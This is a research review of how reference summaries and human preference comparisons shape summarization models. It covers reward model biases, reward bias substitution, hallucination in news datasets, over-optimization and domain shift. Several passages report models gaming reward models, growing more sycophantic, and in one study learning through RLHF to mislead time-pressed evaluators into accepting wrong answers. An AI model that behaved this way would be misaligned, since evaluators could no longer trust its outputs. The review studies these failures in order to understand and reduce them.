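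This result comes from chat reward models scoring answers to questions, so it may not transfer fully to summaries. If it does, a summary that keeps "the study suggests" would score lower than one that drops it, even though the phrase indicates how strong the evidence is. People may share this preference to some degree, since Peters and colleagues' participants and models, taken together, rated hedged conclusions slightly less credible than generic ones.

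In a conversation, a model can also win approval by agreeing with the user. OpenAI's labelers had little opportunity to reward this, because they were judging summaries of other people's posts. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained two small chat models against an existing reward model and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the results. The average sycophancy score rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.08 for one model and from 0.06 to 0.11 for the other. But agreement may be harder to remove than other biases. Fein and colleagues could reduce the effects of length, doubt and answer order by deleting a single direction from a reward model's internal activity, but they report that sycophancy was resistant to this method.

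Formatting and stock phrases can also matter. Liu and colleagues built a test from human votes on chatbot answers in which style conflicts with the answer people preferred. Five reward models picked the preferred answer 33% of the time on average, well below chance. The test consists of difficult cases, so this result is weak evidence of how often style misleads reward models in general. The average also does not separate the effect of formatting from that of other features such as length.

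In a simpler example from the summarization study, Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from r/tifu, where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time, and the larger one did so about 26% of the time. Most of the training posts were about relationships, where such a question is often appropriate, and the smaller model had evidently learned to reward it almost anywhere.

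### How a slight skew grows

A slight preference in the comparisons can dominate what a trained model writes. Suppose an imitation model is equally likely to write a longer or a shorter version of a summary, and the two are otherwise equally good. If labelers choose the longer version 56% of the time, a reward model that predicts this rate exactly will score it higher by log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. The best policy under a KL penalty with weight β then multiplies the odds of the longer version by exp(0.24/β).

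| Labelers choose the longer version | Difference in score | Policy writes it, β = 0.35 | Policy writes it, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 0.04 | 53% of the time | 69% of the time |
| 56% of the time | 0.24 | 67% of the time | 99% of the time |

Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.35 in an early run and 0.05 in their main ones. At β = 1, the policy would match the labelers, writing the longer version 56% of the time. At lower values it exaggerates their preference, because training rewards high scores rather than reproducing the labelers' mix of opinions. The actual percentages may differ, since real training only approximates the best policy and longer summaries usually differ from shorter ones in content too. But OpenAI's models did learn to write summaries near the upper length limit, which is consistent with an exaggerated preference for length.

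This affects how to read studies that find little bias in the data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) analyzed Anthropic's large public collection of comparisons between chat answers. Preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Being chosen had almost no correlation with positive sentiment (0.017) or politeness markers (−0.007).

This evidence suggests that the people who compared the answers did not simply prefer long or polite ones. But an average can hide opposing preferences. People might want a full answer to a practical question and a short refusal of a dangerous one, and these preferences would partly cancel out. Oprea and Bâra also found that giving their best reward model the length of each answer improved its predictions from 0.74 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding toxicity, refusals and similarity to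 the question raised this to 0.84. They conclude that features with little effect individually can matter in combination. The table also shows that, with a weak penalty, even a 51% preference can become a noticeable habit.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues show that subtracting points for length to correct a bias toward it can make a different bias worse. They call this *reward bias substitution*. For example, suppose a reward model gives 0.2 points for length and 0.2 points for a confident tone, neither of which makes a summary better. An imitation model writes three kinds of draft equally often. None is both long and confident, because hedging takes up words. With β = 0.1, the best policy is as follows.

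| Draft | Original reward | After removing the points for length |
|---|---|---|
| Long and hedged | 47% | 11% |
| Short and confident | 47% | 79% |
| Short and hedged | 6% | 11% |

The correction nearly eliminated long drafts. It also raised the share of confident drafts from 47% to 79%, even though the reward for confidence did not change, because a confident tone was now the only way to earn undeserved points. This increase depends on the connection between length and hedging. If the imitation model wrote long, confident drafts as often as the other kinds, confident drafts would make up 88% of the output both before and after the correction.

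Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a small chat model. They penalized each answer in proportion to its length and repeated the training four times at each penalty strength. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both shifts.

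The experiment shows less clearly how the correction reduced accuracy. The model may have dropped its hedges to save words, as the researchers suggest, but it could also have lost some accuracy because it had less room to work out an answer. Someone who checked only length would have missed this loss and judged the correction a success.

The usual tests of reward models would not have revealed the problem either. Developers test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but the trained policy writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. They construct four starting models for which a corrected reward model gets identical test results, but training succeeds cleanly with one and goes wrong in different ways with others. Even knowing the true quality of every test answer would not help.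 None of the 30 published studies of bias correction they surveyed reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere. They recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected reward, using at least two starting models, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together with correctness.

Penalizing length could also favor responses that agree with the user. The same researchers examined 14,375 chatbot responses to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the author were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, though, sycophancy did not change significantly.

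Liu and colleagues offer a partial solution by correcting several biases at once. Training one chat model against the original reward model raised its average answer from 274 to 331 words. With the corrected reward model, the average was 285 words, and sycophancy fell slightly below its starting level. Rated quality was also higher, at 4.53 out of 10 against 4.29. However, their main training results cover quality, wordiness and sycophancy, while the harm in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment appeared in stated confidence and factual accuracy. Those results therefore don't show whether the correction has similar side effects.

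Neither team trained a summarizer. OpenAI's limit of 48 tokens was itself a strict control on length, and labelers liked summaries that covered more of the post. A policy trained to cover more within that limit might drop words like "a bit" or "she thinks", which matter for accuracy but add little coverage. Comparing the hedges in the released summaries with those in the posts would be an easy way to check this.

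### Biases or real preferences

Calling these tastes biases may be unfair to the labelers. A longer summary can contain more of what a reader needs, and the rubric puts essence first and concision fifth. Readers may also be right to want a confident tone when the facts are certain. If so, correcting for these preferences would overrule people who know what they want.

The news ratings give this reply some support. Among the Reddit-trained feedback model's summaries of news articles, each additional 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher on the seven-point scale. The increase was 0.38 points for the Reddit-trained imitation model, whose summaries were also short, and only 0.14 for the news sites' bullet points. If labelers simply liked length, these figures should be closer together. Labelers seem to have rewarded what the extra words contained, although longer bullet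 points might also belong to articles that are harder to summarize.

Hu and colleagues found that labelers clearly favored longer summaries of news. The preference was less clear for Reddit posts, where being in the longest quarter ranked eighth among the features labelers favored. This difference also suggests that labelers were judging what each kind of text needs. But the length limit meant the Reddit summaries could not vary much in length, so a general preference for longer summaries would have been harder to detect there.

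If longer summaries in the data are usually also more complete, a reward model that gives points for length will fit the labelers' choices about as well as one that gives points for completeness. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this ambiguity remains no matter how many comparisons of the same kind are added. To resolve it, researchers have to separate the two features deliberately.

Researchers could give labelers pairs in which one summary has extra words but no extra information, much as Fein and colleagues did with reward models. Labelers who still choose the padded version are responding to length. Researchers could also show labelers the pattern in their past choices and ask whether they stand by it. Some may defend it as a preference, replying that the longer summaries kept details a stranger would need. If a labeler is surprised and wants to change the answers, the pattern is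 probably a bias.

Even a preference that labelers defend may not help readers. For the beach post, researchers could show some strangers only a short summary, others only a long one and others the full post, and compare the advice they give. If the long summary brings people's advice closer to that of full-post readers than the short one does, the labelers were right to prefer it. If both work equally well, the extra words wasted readers' time, which the labelers had little reason to notice because OpenAI paid them by the hour.

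## Which source better teaches factual accuracy

The extra words in a longer summary help a reader only if they are accurate, which can mean either faithful or factual. A summary is faithful if the source text supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true. If a journalist adds a correct date from memory, the summary can be factual without being faithful. A faithful summary can also be false because it repeats a mistake in the article.

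### How true summaries teach invention

Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, print an XSum summary in which Katie Archibald wins omnium gold at the European track championships in Paris. The article paired with it calls her "Archibald, 22" and never mentions the omnium, the championships or Paris. The mismatch comes from how XSum pairs summaries with articles, not from a mistake by the journalist. BBC stories often give such details in the opening sentence and don't repeat them. XSum uses that sentence as the summary, so nothing in the paired article supports the details.

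Supervised fine-tuning still rewards a model for predicting "Katie" and "Paris". Since the article contains neither word, the model can only guess from what it learned earlier about cyclists and championships. Suppose journalists add a missing first name in 80% of such stories, and the model predicts the right name half the time. If it adds names as often as they do, 40% of its summaries of these stories will contain a wrong one, although the journalists got every name right. Its summaries would be more accurate if it left out names it can't predict reliably, but it has few examples of that to learn from, because the journalists knew the names.

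### Unsupported, false or both

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* measured how common this is. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators check the journalists' opening sentences for 500 XSum articles and summaries of the same articles by four models trained on XSum. The annotators distinguished information missing from the article from information that misrepresents it. The table counts only problems that all three annotators marked.

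| Writer | Adds unsupported information | Misrepresents the article | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalists | 73.1% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Recurrent model that can copy words | 63.3% | 19.9% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional model | 71.5% | 17.7% | 78.5% |
| Transformer without pre-training | 68.1% | 19.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer with pre-training | 64.1% | 16.9% | 73.1% |

The models added unsupported information almost as often as the journalists did, as we would expect if they had learned to do this from the journalists. But they misrepresented the article more than twice as often as the journalists did, so many of those errors must come from the models' own weaknesses. In one example, the transformer without pre-training called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London when the article described him as a likely candidate.

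Annotators then checked the models' unfaithful summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google. For the pre-trained transformer, all three annotators agreed that a summary was true in only about one in nine cases. Maynez and colleagues describe over 90% of this model's hallucinations as erroneous, which may be a little high, because one doubtful annotator was enough to keep a summary out of the true group. They presumed the journalists' sentences were factual and did not check them, so the 76.9% is a rate of unsupported content, and the study doesn't show how much of it was false.

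Later evidence suggests that what professional writers add is mostly true. Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of five 2026 models, using four automatic methods to check individual claims against outside sources. The human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average. When the checks used only the source text, the human summaries scored below the models' average on one of the five datasets, which consists of news articles about research. These articles often explain technical terms that the original paper doesn't, and a check against the paper alone counts those explanations as errors.

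A model with more knowledge will guess right more often, so XSum's references should do less harm to a current model than to one from 2020. Knowledge helps much less with Reddit posts. A model may have been trained on other text about Katie Archibald, but it has no other source for how long a stranger has been with her boyfriend. If the stranger mentions this only in her TL;DR, the model can learn to supply such details but not to get them right.

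However, models seem to learn to invent less from TL;DRs than from BBC opening sentences. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) reports AlignScore results for four models on both datasets. AlignScore is an automatic measure of how well the source supports a summary, and higher scores are better.

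| Model | Trained to imitate each dataset's summaries | XSum | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Yes | 61.9 | 84.9 |
| GPT-J | Yes | 59.7 | 89.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | No | 86.1 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | No | 82.5 | 89.1 |

The models that had not imitated either dataset scored 5 to 7 points lower on the news articles, so those articles may be harder to summarize faithfully. The gap was 23 to 30 points for the models that had. The models also differ in other ways, but XSum's references are the most likely reason for most of the extra gap. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues found that putting just five of these references in a prompt made a model less faithful, which supports this explanation.

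### What the highlights leave out and add

The bullet points that CNN and the *Daily Mail* call highlights have a different mixture of faults. Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 cases. Labelers rated the article's opening sentences much higher than the highlights in 20 of them, and the highlights much higher in seven. In those 20 cases, the highlights omitted a key point somewhat more often than they added information, and at least three did both.

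The researchers read the labelers' explanations for these ratings and found them reasonable. A fact that the journalist knew from elsewhere looks made up to a labeler who has only the article. The labeler is right that the article doesn't support it but may be wrong to think it false. A summary that omits the main point can still be faithful to the article, so training a model to avoid unsupported statements would not teach it to fix omissions, the most common fault in these 20 highlights.

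### Filtering out faulty references

A trainer could also keep using existing summaries but discard the bad ones. Guo and colleagues scored every training pair in three news datasets with three automatic measures of factual consistency. They removed any pair in the lowest quarter on any measure, which left 54% of CNN/DailyMail, 58% of XSum and 53% of XL-Sum, another BBC collection. They then trained copies of BART on the filtered data, on the full data, and on random subsets of the same size as the filtered data.

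On a measure that checks the relations between words, filtering raised the score from 0.420 to 0.447 for XSum and from 0.470 to 0.512 for XL-Sum. The random subsets scored 0.413 and 0.461, so having less data does not explain the gain. On CNN/DailyMail, two of the three measures rose slightly and one fell. But Guo and colleagues used the same three measures to filter the data and to test factual consistency, and no human judges assessed the results. The models may partly have learned to write the kind of sentence that scores well on these measures.

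The gains may have been small because the filter kept too much. Maynez and colleagues found that only about 23% of XSum's references are faithful. If the training data is similar, about 60% of the pairs would still be unfaithful after even a perfect filter that kept 58% of them. A stricter filter would leave fewer examples, and probably a biased selection of them, since sentences that stay close to the article pass most easily. A trainer could restore the missing context for CNN/DailyMail by adding the titles, but this isn't possible for XSum because the missing context is the summary itself.

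### Labelers who rewarded copying

Comparisons can teach a model to avoid inventing facts, but sometimes in a crude way. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI's project before the 2020 study, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a small language model on 60,000 judgments in which labelers chose the best of four summaries. One version learned only from these judgments, without seeing any reference summaries. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset for unsupported statements.

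| Training | Accurate summaries of Reddit posts | Accurate summaries of news |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Imitation only | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then judgments | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The judgments-only model was accurate because it copied. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, and a copied sentence usually stays true. The model that learned by imitation paraphrased badly, often swapping names or combining sentences that didn't belong together. Adding judgments afterwards barely improved its accuracy. The model trained on both copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, so starting from human summaries had kept it from learning to rely on copying.

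Ziegler and colleagues suggest two explanations. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, so labelers may have rewarded the summaries that were true. Or some labelers may have checked for copying instead of checking the facts, because it was faster. The second explanation would help explain why labelers preferred the copying model to the human-written summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. In either case, the judgments favored accuracy, but the model did not learn to put a long post accurately into its own words.

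OpenAI trained its labelers much more carefully for the 2020 study. These labelers rated the resulting feedback models as more accurate than the imitation models, even though the feedback models no longer mostly copied. This is the best evidence that comparisons can improve both accuracy and paraphrasing, but it still depends on the labelers having noticed the errors.

### When the question is about overall quality

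Ye and colleagues' results on Reddit posts cast some doubt on that. They compared imitation with training on a public set of human preferences, in which people judged overall quality rather than accuracy. After preference training, BART's AlignScore fell from 84.9 to 73.1 and GPT-J's from 89.6 to 81.5. LLaMA's fell only from 91.4 to 90.2, but it had not been trained to imitate TL;DRs first, so its result is weak evidence of which source is better. A second automatic measure fell for BART and LLaMA but rose for GPT-J.

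Several things could explain the conflict with the 2020 accuracy ratings. Ye and colleagues used different models and training software, AlignScore may give low scores to good paraphrases, and the labelers may have missed errors that AlignScore detected. To find out, someone would have to check each statement in both sets of summaries by hand.

Ye and colleagues also built preference pairs specifically about accuracy. They had each model write two very similar summaries of a post, scored both with two automatic measures, and kept the pair only if the measures agreed on which summary was more accurate. Training on these pairs raised AlignScore for all four models, to 94.2 for BART and 93.8 for GPT-J. Because the two summaries in a pair were so similar, the model had few differences besides accuracy to learn from. No people chose between these summaries, so the result supports training on comparisons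 but doesn't show that human labelers would supply equally good ones.

Ye and colleagues' summaries were more accurate, but when ChatGPT compared overall quality, it chose them over summaries from ordinary preference training only 39% to 43% of the time. The reason it gave was that the other summaries had more detail. The accuracy-trained models had learned to leave out details they might get wrong, and a judge who wants full coverage will tend to push a model to include them again.

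The type and number of errors in constructed pairs also matter. *TrueBrief* (2026) found that preference training made small models most faithful when the data included both unsupported additions and misrepresentations of the source. Inserting far more errors made the results worse.

### What human checkers miss

People often overlook a single error in a summary that is otherwise correct. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people label a summary "faithful" only when they find every sentence faithful. A summary with one false sentence in three should fail, but a reader might pass it because most of it is right. They had five language models judge each sentence in four collections of labeled summaries. In two collections, the human labels followed the average of the sentence judgments more closely than the rule that one false sentence fails the summary, whichever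 model did the judging. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

Summaries that people labeled faithful may still contain errors. All five models flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of these summaries, depending on the collection. A person checked 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The sample is small, and some of the errors were leftover website text in CNN/DailyMail references. The labelers also judged only faithfulness. Labelers who must weigh accuracy against coverage and style would probably miss more errors.

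*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found something similar. Adjudicators reviewed cases where human annotators and language models disagreed about whether a summary contained a hallucination, and they mostly sided with the models. The models had given reasons and pointed to the words in question, which could help adjudicators see real errors but could also persuade them to accept doubtful claims. Some disagreements came from different ideas of what counts as a hallucination.

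Careless checkers also report errors that aren't there. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) had 124 crowd workers mark errors in short highlights of longer descriptions, and only 24% passed the attention checks. When experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages, slightly over half contained no error. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the long source marked it as false. A reward model trained on judgments like these would learn to penalize true details that are hard to find.

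Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make the problem worse by producing errors that people find convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this in question answering and programming, not summarization. They trained a small, now old model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. When the reward model was based on votes from Chatbot Arena, evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of the model's answers after training, but its accuracy hardly improved. On questions it got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before and 70.2% afterwards.

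Nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone, but the evaluators had only three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (around 4,000 words), which would take about 16 minutes to read in full at 250 words a minute. The Reddit posts in the 2020 study have at most about 400 words, so a labeler can read one in under two minutes. The experiment is therefore a better guide to summaries of books and long reports than to two-line summaries of posts.

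### When a labeler can catch the error

Labelers don't need to notice every invention for comparisons to discourage it. Suppose one of two summaries contains an invented detail. Labelers who notice it always choose the other summary. Those who don't notice choose the summary with the invention 60% of the time, because the extra detail makes it seem more complete. If a share *c* of labelers notice, the faithful summary wins with probability

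c + 0.4(1 − c)

Suppose labelers who notice an invented detail always reject the summary containing it, while the others prefer that summary 60% of the time. The accurate summary then wins most comparisons only if more than 1/6 of labelers notice the invention. If the others prefer the invented version 80% of the time, more than 37.5% of labelers must notice. Below these thresholds, the reward model learns to favor the invention. The most dangerous errors are therefore both hard to spot and attractive, such as a plausible extra fact or a finding stated without its qualifications.

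An invented divorce in a summary of a short post is easy to catch. Swapped roles are also easy to catch, at least for the reward models in the 2020 study. The smaller one scored the original summary above the version with swapped roles 92.9% of the time. A missing exception is harder to catch. Stiennon and colleagues print a randomly chosen comparison of two summaries by their larger feedback model, for a post by a veterinary assistant whose dogs have fleas. She writes that Comfortis is the only treatment that has worked, though she worries about its safety. One summary lists Comfortis among the products that fleas are becoming resistant to, which is the opposite of what she wrote. The other repeats her complaint that nothing has worked but omits the exception.

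A careful labeler who noticed both problems would still have to pick a winner or express no preference, and neither answer records that both summaries are misleading. If a model made unsupported statements as often as XSum's journalists, and independently in each summary, then in about 59% of pairs both summaries would contain at least one unsupported statement. Labelers could instead mark each unsupported statement or correct it. Correcting them would also give the model an example of a faithful summary.

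For short texts, comparisons by careful labelers teach accuracy better than references like XSum's, because a labeler can see when the text doesn't support a detail and a model imitating the references can't. Comparisons will also teach the model to leave out true background knowledge, which is right for a Reddit post but not always for a news story about research. For a long text that labelers have no time to read, a summary by someone who knows the subject is safer, provided that the model's input contains what the writer relied on.

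## What each source does under strong optimization and in new domains

Labelers can only judge the summaries they are shown. A policy trained on their judgments is rewarded for whatever scores well, so it may write summaries unlike any they compared. Imitation has a related weakness, because a model that has copied only Reddit users has no examples of how to summarize the news. A trainer therefore needs to know how well each source works when training optimizes strongly for a score and when the texts change.

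### Pushing a reward model too far

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one early version of their reward model, using weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the original posters' TL;DRs. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted that they would do well. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. This is *over-optimization*, raising a learned score so far that quality by human judgment falls.

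The researchers measured how far each policy had moved from the imitation model using KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own summaries. One heavily optimized policy reached 250. Summaries had at most 48 tokens, so this is more than 5 per token, which means the policy typically made its chosen tokens over 180 times as likely as the imitation model did. Labelers would hardly ever have seen text like that in the summaries they compared.

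Quality is likely to fall under strong optimization when the reward model gives a few unusual summaries scores that are far too high. If its errors were modest and equally common everywhere, stronger optimization would bring smaller and smaller gains, but not a decline. Suppose the reward model overrates one strange draft in 10,000 from the imitation model by 2 points, and all the other drafts tie. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts will be a strange one about 0.2% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 2,048 will be a strange one about 19% of the time. Reinforcement learning can produce strange summaries far more often. The best policy multiplies their odds by exp(2/β), so it writes one about 3% of the time at β = 0.35 and practically always at β = 0.05.

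Stiennon and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward model's limited size and to the small, fairly narrow set of comparisons it was trained on. Trainers can address the second cause by showing labelers the new, overrated summaries and training the reward model again, which is roughly what Stiennon and colleagues did by collecting comparisons in batches. Existing summaries can't be extended in this way because the people who wrote them never saw the model's mistakes.

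### Word overlap as a target

ROUGE measures a summary's word overlap with existing human summaries, which gives a trainer a score to maximize. Stiennon and colleagues compared it with three reward models, using best-of-N selection from up to 2,048 summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model. Labelers' approval peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and then fell faster.

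The peak is low partly because the highest possible ROUGE score goes to an exact copy of the author's TL;DR, which would only tie with that TL;DR in a comparison. A reward model has no such limit. But the limit doesn't explain why approval peaked early and then dropped, since a tie would still be a good result for a small imitation model. A summary can share many words with the reference and still connect them wrongly, and picking the highest-scoring of 2,048 summaries tends to select such cases.

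Another score based on existing human summaries, the probability that the imitation model gives a summary, did no better. When both summaries came from a feedback model, labelers preferred the one with the higher probability at most 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and a larger imitation model did not reliably help. The reward models still agreed with labelers on 62% of these pairs.

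Both sources fail as targets under strong enough optimization, but scores built from existing summaries fail with less of it. This is more of a problem for optimizing ROUGE than for imitating the summaries, because imitation doesn't involve searching for high-scoring outputs.

### From Reddit posts to news stories

When Stiennon and colleagues tried their Reddit-trained models on news, the feedback model's summaries got higher ratings than the imitation model's even though they copied less. About 51% of their word pairs appeared in the same order in the article, compared with 57% for the imitation model. The reward model also carried over to news, where its judgments of summaries matched labelers' judgments 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labelers agreed with each other (66.9%).

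Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, again tested transfer from Reddit to CNN/DailyMail, with newer models and several training methods. They used the TL;DRs for imitation and Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons for preference training. Their main model was the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B.

One of the methods, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), needs no separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the best policy satisfies r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant. DPO puts this expression in place of r in the reward model's loss, and the constant cancels because both summaries are of the same post:

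loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

Training then raises the probability of each chosen summary relative to the rejected one. DPO is an *offline* method that uses the same fixed set of pairs throughout training. PPO and *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) are *online* methods, in which the policy writes new summaries during training and a reward model scores them. In GRPO, the policy writes several summaries of each post, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

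The table gives win rates against the human reference summaries, with a language model, GPT-5-nano, as the judge.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 44.97% | 15.96% |
| Imitating TL;DRs | 59.57% | 36.07% |
| Imitating TL;DRs, then PPO on Reddit comparisons | 44.30% | 59.69% |
| Imitating TL;DRs, then GRPO on Reddit comparisons | 62.57% | 58.78% |
| Imitating TL;DRs, then DPO on Reddit comparisons | 89.87% | 58.09% |
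| Imitating TL;DRs and news bullet points | 61.56% | 57.31% |
| Imitating both, then DPO on Reddit comparisons | 87.72% | 68.50% |

DPO and GRPO did about equally well on news, but DPO's Reddit score is 31.78 points above its news score, while GRPO's gap is only 3.79 because it gained so little on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues, who emphasize this gap, instead conclude that GRPO avoids specializing too much in Reddit. PPO's news score is similar to the other two, and its Reddit score fell below that of the imitation model it started from, which the researchers partly blame on unstable training.

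The news column is more informative. Adding Reddit comparisons to the imitation of TL;DRs raised the news win rate by about 22 points with each of these three methods, even though those comparisons included no news summaries. Adding the news sites' own bullet points to the imitation data raised it by 21 points, and doing both raised it by 32. A trainer moving to a new kind of text can therefore gain about as much from existing summaries of that text as from comparisons of summaries of the old kind, and the most from using both.

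Starting with imitation also seems to help a model carry what it learns from comparisons into new domains. When Karouzos and colleagues applied DPO without that step, the model still won 85.17% of the time on Reddit but only 38.29% on news.

These results depend on the model and the method. With OLMo-3-7B, another open model, imitation of TL;DRs left a gap of only 4.05 points, and the ranking of the two main methods reversed, with a gap of −0.96 points for DPO and 8.30 for GRPO. One version of ORPO, another offline method, gave Llama a news score of 35.30%, no better than imitation alone. Llama's news score also depended on training order. It was 56.40% when Llama imitated the news bullet points before the TL;DRs, but 35.22% in the reverse order.

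A further test, on question answering rather than summarization, shows how norms from the old domain can persist. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama on preferences from a forum for engineers and tested it on cooking questions. When asked why people put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the model mostly discussed smoke, dripping fat and the danger of an oven fire. An ordinary judge found answers like this helpful. When the researchers told the judge to penalize answers in the wrong style for a cooking forum, the model's win rate fell from 61.45% to 57.62%. A summarizer trained on Reddit could similarly apply Reddit's norms for summaries to other texts without losing many comparisons.

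### Winning with a template

The highest news scores came from training data that contained no human comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, summarize the news articles. They then built preference pairs in which the machine summary always won and the site's own bullet points always lost. DPO on these pairs raised the news win rate to 78.50%. Training the model only to imitate the machine summaries raised it to 83.37%.

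Many of the resulting summaries opened with "The article discusses", then covered what the author argues or advises, and then what the article recommends. An exact search for this template matched about 10% of the new model's summaries and 10.5% of the larger model's, but only about 0.2% of the human references and the summaries by Reddit-trained models. For an article about a holiday on the Greek island of Kefalonia, the model trained on Reddit comparisons called the island "still remarkably unspoilt", while the model trained on the synthetic pairs wrote that the article discusses the island and that the author describes staying in a villa.

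The template suits a reader who wants to know what kind of article this is, but it uses words to describe the article instead of Kefalonia. The judge did not penalize this, since it was shown one pair at a time and each summary was fluent and orderly by itself.

There are other reasons to be careful with this judge. Karouzos and colleagues checked it against people only on question answering, where it agreed with individual annotators 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The model that had imitated machine summaries of news also won 95.70% of its comparisons on Reddit, though it had not trained on any Reddit posts. The judge may have favored the larger model's style, or its length, since the models could write up to 1,024 tokens. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier research in which model judges favored text that they could easily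 predict, whoever had written it. The news bullet points are also easy to beat.

### Fewer different summaries

Preference training also reduced variety. Karouzos and colleagues had each version of Llama write 16 summaries of each of 500 texts, and measured how much the 16 differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means they are all the same. The model that only imitated TL;DRs scored 0.46. DPO on Reddit comparisons lowered this to 0.24, and offline training on the synthetic pairs lowered it to 0.07 or 0.08. The online methods kept more variety when they used the synthetic pairs, at 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO.

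In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's outputs less varied than supervised fine-tuning did. The outputs varied less both when the model responded repeatedly to the same input and when it responded to different inputs.

Part of the cause may be that labelers like text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias*. They cite psychological research in which people like things they have met before and judge easily read statements to be truer. To see what such a taste does to a model, suppose that the reward is

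r(y) = q(y) + α log π₀(y)

where q is the real quality of summary y, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and α measures the labelers' liking for the familiar. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). Since exp((α/β) log π₀(y)) is the same as π₀(y) raised to the power α/β, we get

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

Equally good summaries have the same last factor, so only the first factor affects their relative chances. An exponent above 1 makes likely summaries more likely and rare ones rarer. The table shows this for three equally good summaries of one post.

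| Summary | Starting model | Exponent 1.4 | Exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 68% | 89% |
| Vivid | 30% | 26% | 11% |
| Joking | 10% | 6% | 0.4% |

The plain summary gained because it was already common, not because anyone judged it to be better. In an imitation model, it would have been common because most authors wrote that way. A preference for the familiar therefore makes the majority style in the existing summaries even more common.

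Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a collection of chat answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how predictable each answer was under two pre-trained models, which gave estimates of 0.57 and 0.65. Being one standard deviation more predictable raised an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%. Some of this effect may reflect real quality, because the pairs were matched only on correctness, and clear answers are often both more predictable and easier to use.

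Putting these estimates straight into the formula would also overstate the effect, because they apply to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a summary of 28 tokens, 0.57 has to be divided by 28, which gives an α of about 0.02. At β = 0.05, the exponent is then about 1.4. Using 0.57 directly would give an exponent over 12, and the policy would almost always write the plain summary.

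The evidence is weaker for summaries. *Verbalized Sampling* reports how often pre-trained models gave a higher probability to the answer that people or other judges had chosen. They did so in 56% to 62% of pairs in three general preference collections. In Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, the figure was 52% to 56%, depending on the model. With 2,500 pairs per collection, the lowest figure is hard to distinguish from chance. The test also did not correct for quality.

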